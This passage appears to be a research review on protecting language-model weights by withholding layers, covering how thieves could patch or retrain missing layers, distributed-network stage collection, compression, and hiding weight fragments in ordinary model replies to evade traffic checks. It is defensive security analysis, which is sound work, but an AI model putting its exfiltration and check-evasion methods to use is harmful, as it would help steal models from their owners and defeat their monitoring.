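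The 60% figure can't be compared directly with the roughly 0.6% of the original number of training tokens that NVIDIA used to retrain a model that had lost half its layers. The 0.6% is a share of Meta's 15 trillion tokens, while the 60% is a share of fewer than 20 billion, so the attacker on the scrambled model reached a perplexity of 20 with far less text than NVIDIA used. The test shows that mismatched weights are only a little better than random ones as a starting point for a modest target. It measured only perplexity on web text, and it doesn't show how much training it would take to recover everything a model learned from trillions of tokens.

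An attacker on a real network might have fewer mismatches to repair. The seven-stage network of Avraham and colleagues has six boundaries, whereas the test model had one between each pair of adjacent layers, of which it had 16. Long and colleagues found that the best learning rate was close to the usual one for fine-tuning when few boundaries were mismatched, and close to the one for training from scratch when many were. That suggests a few mismatches are easier to fix, but they report what the repair required only for many. The attack they tested was ordinary fine-tuning, and a method designed specifically to defeat the scheme might do better.

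Long and colleagues simulated everything on single machines, using models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters. They also assume that most participants are honest, and they leave out side channels, such as information leaked through timing.

Long and colleagues discuss one direct weakness. Participants see the vectors that pass through their stage as well as its weights, and under certain conditions they could use these vectors to work out how two mismatched pieces fit together. Extraction would then take almost no compute compared with training. Long and colleagues argue that these conditions are very unlikely to arise by chance, and that an attacker who tried to create them would have to send abnormal output. They say the network could detect this output by comparing it with earlier output and with output from other copies of the same stage. This is plausible, but they report no test of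 the detection.

Long and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme also prevents safety evaluations that need access to the weights, and that it could help someone run a harmful service without fear of a takedown. They suggest that participants jointly monitor the model's behaviour instead.

### A group that holds most stages at once

Stages taken at the same moment still fit together, so the scheme does little against a group whose members hold nearly all the stages at once. Long and colleagues exclude that case by assuming that attackers control only a small fraction of the machines.

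If such a group lacks one stage in the middle, redundancy matters again, but dropping the stage no longer works. The missing stage contained the matrices that converted the residual stream from the coordinates of the boundary below to those of the boundary above, so the next stage would receive vectors it cannot use. The group can still see the vectors on both sides of the gap, which is what a linear patch requires. Nobody seems to have tested how well a patch would work here.

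The attacker's other option is retraining. Long and colleagues mention an attacker who holds a large part of an unprotected model, keeps it fixed and trains the rest, but they do not measure how much training this requires. The experiments on shortened models suggest that it can be a small fraction of full training when few layers are missing.

The scheme does not hinder an interrupted thief if the owner stores the model in the usual way, because all the layers in a set of weight files match. An owner could in principle keep changing the stored weights so that files copied hours apart would not fit together, but a single unchanged backup would defeat this. Long and colleagues designed the scheme for a different problem.

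### Training that makes layers easier to lose

An owner who leaves the coordinates alone can still influence how much the layers depend on each other through training. Some training methods are designed to reduce that dependence, including LayerSkip, described earlier. LayerDrop, a simpler method from 2020, skips layers at random during training so that people can later run a shallower version of the model.

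Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Drop Dropout*, studied random skipping in more than 2,400 training runs. For each text sequence, a layer computes

h_l = h_(l-1) + (r / (1 − p)) × f_l(h_(l-1)),

where r is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. Dividing by 1 − p keeps the layer's average contribution the same. In the best recipe, p rises from zero at the first layer to a maximum at the last, and all the rates decline to zero by the end of training.

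The table gives perplexities calculated from the losses in the paper. Nobody retrained or patched these models after removing layers.

| Model size | Highest skipping rate in training | Intact | Every second layer missing | Top quarter of the layers missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion | none | 6.4 | 71 | 52 |
| 1.8 billion | 60% | 6.3 | 9.8 | 10.3 |
| 3.9 billion | none | 5.7 | 630 | 46 |
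| 3.9 billion | 80% | 5.7 | 8.4 | 8.5 |
| 8.2 billion | 99% | 5.3 | 7.3 | 5.9 |

The last column matches an interrupted theft in which the thief has the output projection but lacks the top quarter of the layers. Losing those layers multiplied perplexity by eight in the ordinary 3.9-billion-parameter model but raised it by only 12% in the largest model trained with skipping. A stolen copy of the model trained with skipping may be worse at arithmetic and programming than this suggests, but it would be a much better starting point for repair than a copy of the ordinary model.

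Developers have a reason to train with layer skipping, because the runs in the table that did so used 15 to 25% less training compute and the intact models were about as good. Withholding the bottom layers probably still works for an owner who trains this way, because this recipe never skips the first layer.

Which missing layers a model can tolerate depends on which layers are skipped in training. When Elhoushi and colleagues skipped only every second layer, the smaller models best tolerated the loss of scattered layers but did not get better at working without their top layers.

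Fine-tuning can also make a model more tolerant of skipped computation. *What Layers When* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter Llama with gates trained to select what to skip. With 10% of the computation skipped, its accuracy on LAMBADA fell from 40% to 28%, while random skipping lowered the ordinary model's accuracy from 31% to 13%. A thief would probably get less than 28%, because the gates would not determine which layers were missing.

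The training objective may also affect which layers are redundant. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* found that the layers easiest to skip in the diffusion model LLaDA were in the first 40 to 60% of the stack.

### Training that makes late layers matter more

Making late layers matter more is harder than making them matter less. *CascadeFormer* (Ahmad, Cao and Yun, 2026) offers an explanation based on how training signals reach each layer. In an ordinary pre-norm model, an early layer receives signals through every layer above it, while the last layers receive them through only a few. Training that adds losses at intermediate layers, as LayerSkip does, gives the early layers still more of the signal. In a released LayerSkip model, most of the damage from removing single layers came from removing the first few.

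To test the explanation, they first scaled the gradients so that every layer received signals of equal size, which made the deep layers less important. They then took an eight-layer model and ran its last four layers two, three, three and five times in a row, respectively, reusing the same weights. This increased the number of signals reaching the last layer from 2 to 20, and removing the late layers did more damage than before.

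Repeating layers would appeal to an owner because a thief who lacks one repeated layer loses several steps of the computation. But the evidence comes from a very small model, which Ahmad and colleagues did not try to repair after removing layers. The thief would also need to rebuild only one set of weights to restore all the repeats.

Kapl and colleagues grew a model during training, which also made its late layers harder to skip. Elhoushi and colleagues instead skipped layers less often as training went on. They describe this as a form of growth too, since the model effectively gets deeper, but it made late layers easier to skip. Starting shallow therefore does not by itself make late layers essential. The results may differ because the late layers in Elhoushi and colleagues' model were present from the start and had to work with constantly changing neighbours.

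### New residual designs

Several developers have begun to change the residual stream. Hyper-Connections replace the single stream with several parallel ones, usually four, and use learned weights to control how each layer reads from, writes to and mixes them. A variant called mHC restricts the mixing to keep training stable.

Attention Residuals replace the plain sum. The input to each attention or feed-forward part l is a weighted average of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier parts,

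input_l = Σ a_(l,i) × v_i, where a_(l,i) = softmax over i of [ w_l · Norm(v_i) ].

Here v_0 is the embedding, v_i is the output of part i, and w_l is a learned vector. In an ordinary transformer every earlier output has a weight of 1, so later layers cannot weight some outputs more than others. To save memory, a block version sums the outputs within each group of layers, then averages over the groups.

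Some large models use these designs. *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) reports that the outputs of a 48-billion-parameter model were more even in size across its depth. This weakens one cause of small updates in late layers, the growth of the residual stream. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model that uses the block version, with four transformer layers per block.

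The most direct evidence on missing layers comes from *DepthBench*, in which Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained ten designs with about 400 million parameters each. They skipped or swapped layers in the last three quarters of 32-layer models. The first two columns of figures give the share of layer pairs with a strong effect, meaning that skipping the lower layer changed the upper one's update by more than 45%, or that swapping the two changed the loss by more than 15%. The last column describes accuracy on a multiple-choice science test after they removed one layer.

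| Design | Strong effect from skipping | Strong effect from swapping | Removing one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pre-norm | about 1% | about 8% | Large drop only for the first layer |
| Hyper-Connections | about 7% | about 35% | Similar to pre-norm |
| Attention Residuals, full version | about 16% | about 46% | Drops at more layers, largest for the first and last |

Changes to normalisation alone, including LayerNorm Scaling, produced few strong effects. Hyper-Connections made layers depend on each other more, but removing one layer still did little harm on the multiple-choice test. Stronger dependence therefore does not guarantee that a thief needs every layer. Only the full version of Attention Residuals looks clearly less tolerant of losing a layer, though the test may understate the damage in all three designs.

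Large models do not necessarily use the versions with the strongest effects. According to Wang, Huang and colleagues, Kimi K3 uses the block version of Attention Residuals and DeepSeek V4 uses a form of Hyper-Connections related to mHC. In their tests, mHC was much less sensitive to swapped layers than the original Hyper-Connections. In the 32-layer model with block Attention Residuals, the first eight layers mostly took the embedding as input again instead of building on each other's output. That might make removing a single early layer less damaging, which would weaken the case for withholding early layers, but the single-layer removal tests covered only the three designs in the table.

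None of these studies tested theft, and none of the experiments on new residual designs patched or retrained a model after removing layers. A design that degrades more when layers are skipped could still be easy to repair. With full Attention Residuals, for example, the layers above a gap can directly receive every output from below it, which might help a thief who retrains them.

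## How many layers must stay secret

The number of layers an owner must keep secret depends on what the owner wants to prevent. Withholding one or two layers can stop a thief from running the incomplete model as it is, but stopping a well-funded thief from repairing it may require withholding most of the model.

| The owner wants to prevent | What the evidence supports withholding | Main gap in the evidence |
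|---|---|---|
| A copy that works without retraining | The first one or two layers, about 3–7% of the stack | No exact search covers a model above 14 billion parameters |
| A copy that reasons as well as the original | About a quarter of the layers, including the first ones and some from the middle | Nobody has tested this combination |
| A copy much cheaper than training a new model | No known share | Nobody has attacked withheld bottom layers with a large budget |

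### A copy that works without retraining

The first layer is the best one to withhold, because skipping it ruins the model and a ReplaceMe patch cannot repair a gap there.

An owner who withholds other layers must withhold more of them, and the result is less certain. Losing the top quarter of the layers badly damages an ordinary model but hardly affects one trained with random layer skipping. A thief who can patch the gaps may also manage with many layers missing. With 16 of its 64 layers removed and the gaps patched, Qwen3.8-27B averaged 66.8% on five multiple-choice tests, compared with 72.8% when intact. With 24 removed, it averaged 59.8%. Guessing would score about 35%, so the model kept 84% of its margin over guessing in the first case and 66% in the second. Su and colleagues chose which layers to remove so as to protect the test scores. A thief could not make that choice, but an owner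 who picks layers carelessly might withhold much the same ones.

The choice of layers can matter more than their number. With 15 of Qwen3-14B's 40 layers missing, the model scored 53.3% on MMLU when the missing layers were chosen to preserve that score and at most 26.7% when they were chosen by other methods.

### A copy that reasons as well as the original

Fewer missing layers are enough to harm written reasoning. In experiments by Shrestha and colleagues, Llama and Qwen models missing two layers kept roughly 85–90% of their generative performance after retraining. Keeping two layers secret may therefore be enough against a thief with one GPU, if the owner only needs the copy to be noticeably worse. Llama kept 63% when a quarter of its layers were missing.

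On-policy distillation weakens the case for withholding only a quarter of the layers. After an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model lost a quarter of its layers, distillation restored most of its GSM8K score but less of its programming ability. A thief needs detailed probabilities from the intact model to do this, so an owner who does not provide them can probably withhold fewer layers.

These experiments removed the layers whose removal hurt performance least. Withholding the first layers and some of the middle layers that arithmetic depends on should make recovery harder, but how much harder is unknown.

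### A copy much cheaper than a new model

For this aim, the useful measure is the excludability ratio, with the figure of 0.1 from Long and colleagues as a rough target.

For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, a tenth of the compute covers about 1.5 trillion tokens of training. NVIDIA used a sixteenth as many tokens to retrain half of Llama 3.1 8B. After further tuning, the result came fairly close to the original on GSM8K but not in programming. Nobody has shown how much of the remaining gap more training would close, so withholding half the layers may not be enough if they are all middle or late ones.

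The bottom layers look safer, but the evidence covers only attacks that used little data. The largest attack by Huang and colleagues used 500,000 examples. Even at 1,000 tokens each, that is half a billion tokens per pass, while a tenth of a multi-trillion-token training run is hundreds of billions.

Retraining a missing bottom layer takes more compute per token than retraining a missing top layer. Training has three steps, which take about the same amount of compute: running the model forwards, carrying the error signal back through the layers, and calculating the changes to the weights. A thief who lacks only the top layer can freeze the others and do little more than the first step. A thief who lacks only the bottom layer also has to carry the error signal back through the whole stack, which takes the total to about two thirds of the compute of normal training. To keep the ratio of retraining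 compute to original training compute below 0.1, that thief would have to succeed with less than 15% of the original number of tokens. This may well be possible when 31 of 32 layers are already trained.

An owner with this aim should not rely on withholding a small set of layers. Limiting each party to a small part of the model, or using weights that change over time, is safer.

### A model split into 16 stages

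In a volunteer network, a participant who keeps leaving and rejoining can collect more stages over time. Suppose that a model has S stages and that a participant has collected each one with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that at most k stages are missing is

P = Σ C(S, j) × (1 − q)^j × q^(S−j), summed over j = 0, 1, …, k,

where j is the number of missing stages and C(S, j) is the number of ways to choose them.

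With 16 stages and q = 0.5, a participant who needs all 16 has a chance of 0.5^16, or about 0.000015. If any 12 are enough, the chance is 0.038, about 2,500 times higher.

Some stages may be indispensable. If the participant must have the first and the last, and at most four of the other 14 may be missing, the chance is

0.5² × P(at most 4 of 14 missing) = 0.25 × 0.090 = 0.022.

Two indispensable stages therefore lower the risk by only about 40%. Su and colleagues found three critical groups among the 16 in Llama-3.1-8B. With three indispensable stages and up to four others missing, the chance would still be 0.017.

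| Chance of having each stage | All 16 needed | Any 12 enough | First, last and any 10 others enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 1 in 800 million | 1 in 1.5 billion |
| 0.5 | 0.000015 | 0.038 | 0.022 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

Redundancy multiplies the risk by the largest factor when the participant is unlikely to get any given stage, but the risk is then still tiny. Redundancy matters more in practice once the participant has collected most of the model.

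Long and colleagues estimate q from the size of the network. If an attacker controls a fraction p of the machines, each stage has R copies, and the network reassigns machines at each of T time steps, then

q = 1 − (1 − p)^(RT) ≈ pRT,

and the chance of collecting every stage is about (pRT)^S. They consider values of p between 0.00001 and 0.01, with roughly 3 to 100 copies of each stage and 10 to 100 stages. The estimate assumes that every stage is necessary. If k may be missing and pRT is small, it becomes

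C(S, k) × (pRT)^(S−k),

which is 1,820 × (pRT)^12 for 16 stages with four missing.

The short formula, (pRT)^16, is accurate only while pRT is well below 1. With p = 0.001 and R = 10, the attacker has a 50% chance of holding any given stage after about 69 steps. At that point the formula gives about 0.003, nearly 200 times the exact figure of 0.000015.

Redundancy more than halves the time a patient attacker has to wait. With the same p and R, the attacker needs about 316 steps for an even chance of success if all 16 stages are necessary, 125 if any 12 are enough, and 151 if those 12 must include the first and last. With time-varying weights, the attacker would have to collect the stages within three steps. Even if 12 were enough, the chance of doing so in any given three steps would be below one in a quadrillion.

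These figures are only illustrative. Real networks may keep a participant on one stage, which breaks the independence assumption. Stages also keep changing while a participant collects them during training, even without deliberate protection. Whether 12 stages are enough also depends on which four are missing, what the participant can do to repair the gap and how good the copy has to be.

### Copying a model through its own replies

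An intruder may have to copy a model far more slowly than an open network connection would allow. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, consider an attacker who has broken into a server that runs a model. The owner limits outgoing traffic to what users need and checks its format, so the attacker hides pieces of the weights in ordinary replies to accounts they control. The number of days this takes, and the chance of finishing undetected, are

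T = M × c / (E × N × s)

chance of success = (1 − d)^T.

M is the model's size in bits, E the number of bits each account receives per day, N the number of accounts, s the share of those bits that can carry hidden data, and d the daily chance of detection. The paper calls c the compression ratio, which usually means a number above 1, but the formula is correct only if c is the fraction of the original size that remains. For example, 16-fold compression means c = 1/16. The paper's estimates use c this way, with c = 1/32.

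For a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, Brown and colleagues assume 200,000 accounts that each receive ten pages of text a day, hidden data in a tenth of the traffic, and a 0.1% daily chance of detection. The table applies their formulas to complete and incomplete copies, ignoring the embedding and output projection.

| What the attacker copies | Days needed | Chance of finishing undetected |
|---|---|---|
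| All layers, uncompressed | 6,000 | 0.2% |
| Three quarters of the layers, uncompressed | 4,500 | 1.1% |
| Half the layers, uncompressed | 3,000 | 5% |
| All layers, compressed 16-fold | 375 | 69% |
| Three quarters of the layers, compressed 16-fold | 281 | 75% |
| Half the layers, compressed 16-fold | 188 | 83% |

Leaving out a quarter of the layers makes the theft 1.33 times as fast, and leaving out half makes it twice as fast. Compression saves far more time. If users also receive one image a day, stealing the complete uncompressed model takes about 118 days, while stealing the compressed one takes about a week.

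The compression method divides each weight matrix into small groups of numbers and replaces each group with the closest entry in a shared list. It then compresses the remaining errors in the same way, up to four times. The thief rebuilds the matrices and retrains the model to repair the damage. A thief can do this extra work because the compressed model doesn't have to run efficiently straight away, as it does in ordinary compression.

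The 16-fold figure comes from compressing Qwen2-1.5B to 1.15 bits per parameter, which is closer to 14-fold when compared with the usual 16 bits. After retraining on a billion tokens, the compressed model scored 54.9% on MMLU, down from 56.5% before compression. Random weights retrained the same way scored 25.6%, so the compressed weights had clearly preserved most of what MMLU measures. But perplexity on web text was about 50% higher than before compression, and the paper included no generative benchmark. The larger Qwen2-7B, compressed to 1.5 bits per parameter and retrained on only 50 million tokens, fell from 70.5% to 48.5% on MMLU. The paper suggested that compression could reach 100-fold or more, but it based this on how closely the compressed weights of Llama-3-70B match the originals and did not test the resulting model.

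Even so, a thief who wants to copy less data seems much better off compressing the model than leaving layers out. NVIDIA's half-depth Llama lost more on MMLU than the compressed Qwen2-1.5B did, despite far more retraining, although the models and methods differ.

### When the theft stops halfway

Layer redundancy matters more if the owner interrupts the copying. Brown and colleagues assume that a partial copy is worth far less than a full one, and count an attack as a failure if the owner detects it before the end. With 16-fold compression in the text-only case, about 14% of attempts would stop between halfway and completion, and the formula counts all of them as complete failures.

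How useful a partial copy is to an attacker depends on which layers are missing. A copy without the bottom layers may be close to worthless to an attacker with a modest budget, while one without the top two can be a good starting point for rebuilding the model. A partial copy can also help someone attack the original model, even if it does not replace it. In the image networks studied in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, recovering more of the lower layers helped the attacker construct slightly altered images that the original network misclassified.

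Unlike a thief who finds only weight files, an attacker who controls the server can choose which layers to copy. Because the complete model runs there, they may also be able to observe the vectors on both sides of any gap, so the owner cannot assume they lack the data needed to fit a linear patch. Keeping the bottom layers secret helps only if they are on a separate machine that the attacker has not broken into.

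If half a model is enough for the thief, the formula gives a chance of success equal to the square root of the chance for a full theft. The chance rises from 0.2% to 5% for the slow, uncompressed theft, but only from 69% to 83% for the compressed one. The assumption that a partial copy has little value therefore matters most where the owner's other defences make a full theft unlikely.

### Defences against slow copying

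Stricter limits on outgoing traffic slow the theft of both complete and partial copies. Halving the permitted traffic cancels the time a thief saves by leaving out half the layers. Checking whether a server's replies match what the model should have produced can slow theft much more. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that such checks extend a two-day theft to more than a year. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) points out that they limit hidden transmission but don't eliminate it, because the server still has to send replies.

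Brown and colleagues test three defences that change the weights. The first is to train the model so that the rows of its weight matrices are less correlated, because correlations make the weights easier to compress. After 100 million tokens of this training, the compressed copy was only 3 to 10% larger, which is much too little to offset the saving from omitting even a quarter of the layers.

Another defence keeps rotating the attention matrices so that fragments copied at different times do not match. The rotations leave the product of two matrices unchanged, and an attacker can use that product to partly realign the fragments. In a test on one layer, a few tens of training steps then made the weights useful again, though relearning a whole model this way seemed much harder.

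The third defence, a forensic watermark, hides a 128-bit record of a layer's origin in small changes to the layer's weights. It can help the owner identify a stolen copy and find out where and when it leaked, but it does not prevent theft. The record survived fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, far less than the retraining discussed here. The experiment marked only one layer and did not test deliberate removal of the record. An owner worried about partial theft should mark every layer separately, since a thief might not have the one marked layer or might discard it.

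### Testing a withholding scheme

Schemes that protect part of a network have often failed when other researchers attacked them. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) found exploitable weaknesses in existing methods that shield part of a network in protected hardware. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) built close copies of language models despite many published schemes for disguising their weights. An owner should therefore test a scheme against more attacks than the one its designer had in mind.

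The test that needs the least compute is to drop the withheld layers and run the rest. If the owner doesn't know which block a thief will lack, they can try them all. A 32-layer model has only 528 possible contiguous blocks, and a short text is enough to find those whose removal does little harm. The test also shows whether training has made the model unusually tolerant of missing layers.

The tester should then patch the gap using whatever the expected holder could obtain. A customer can record the vectors around locked layers, so the tester should fit a full matrix to them. For a thief with only weight files, the tester should instead correct the size of the residual stream by trial and error, or train a patch on public text. Testing a ReplaceMe patch alone is not enough, because other methods sometimes do better.

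Retraining should then begin from several starting points:

- the shortened model with the gap left empty
- new layers that initially add nothing to the residual stream
- layers averaged from the neighbours of the gap
- new layers with random weights

Random filling alone probably makes middle layers look safer than they are. The tester should also try several learning rates. If the model will have a public interface, the tests should include training on the model's own answers and, where the interface allows it, on-policy distillation.

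A control run is necessary to find out how much the stolen weights contribute. The tester trains a model of the same design from random weights on the same data, then calculates

contribution = (score of the rebuilt copy − score of the control) / (score of the original − score of the control).

When Huang and colleagues locked the top two layers of Llama-2-70B, the rebuilt model scored 63.6% on MMLU, the original 63.1% and a model with all layers locked 23.0%, which gives a contribution of about 101%. On GSM8K the scores were 27.8%, 53.2% and 0%, which gives 52%. Testing only on MMLU would suggest that the scheme had failed completely, while testing only on GSM8K would miss how much knowledge had leaked. A second control, a freely available model trained on the same answers, shows whether the theft gives the attacker anything they could not have downloaded.

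Generative benchmarks should cover arithmetic, programming and long reasoning, and should allow repeated attempts. A shortened model may solve many more problems in several attempts than in one, and a thief who can check answers automatically could generate several and keep a correct one.

Finally, the tester should repeat the retraining with several budgets, because a test with a small budget can underestimate the attacker. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, more data clearly helped when the last layer was missing but hardly helped when the first was missing. The second result is encouraging for the owner, but performance could still improve suddenly at a budget nobody has tried. The largest budget tested should therefore match what the expected thief could spend, and the owner should rerun the tests whenever the model's design or training changes.
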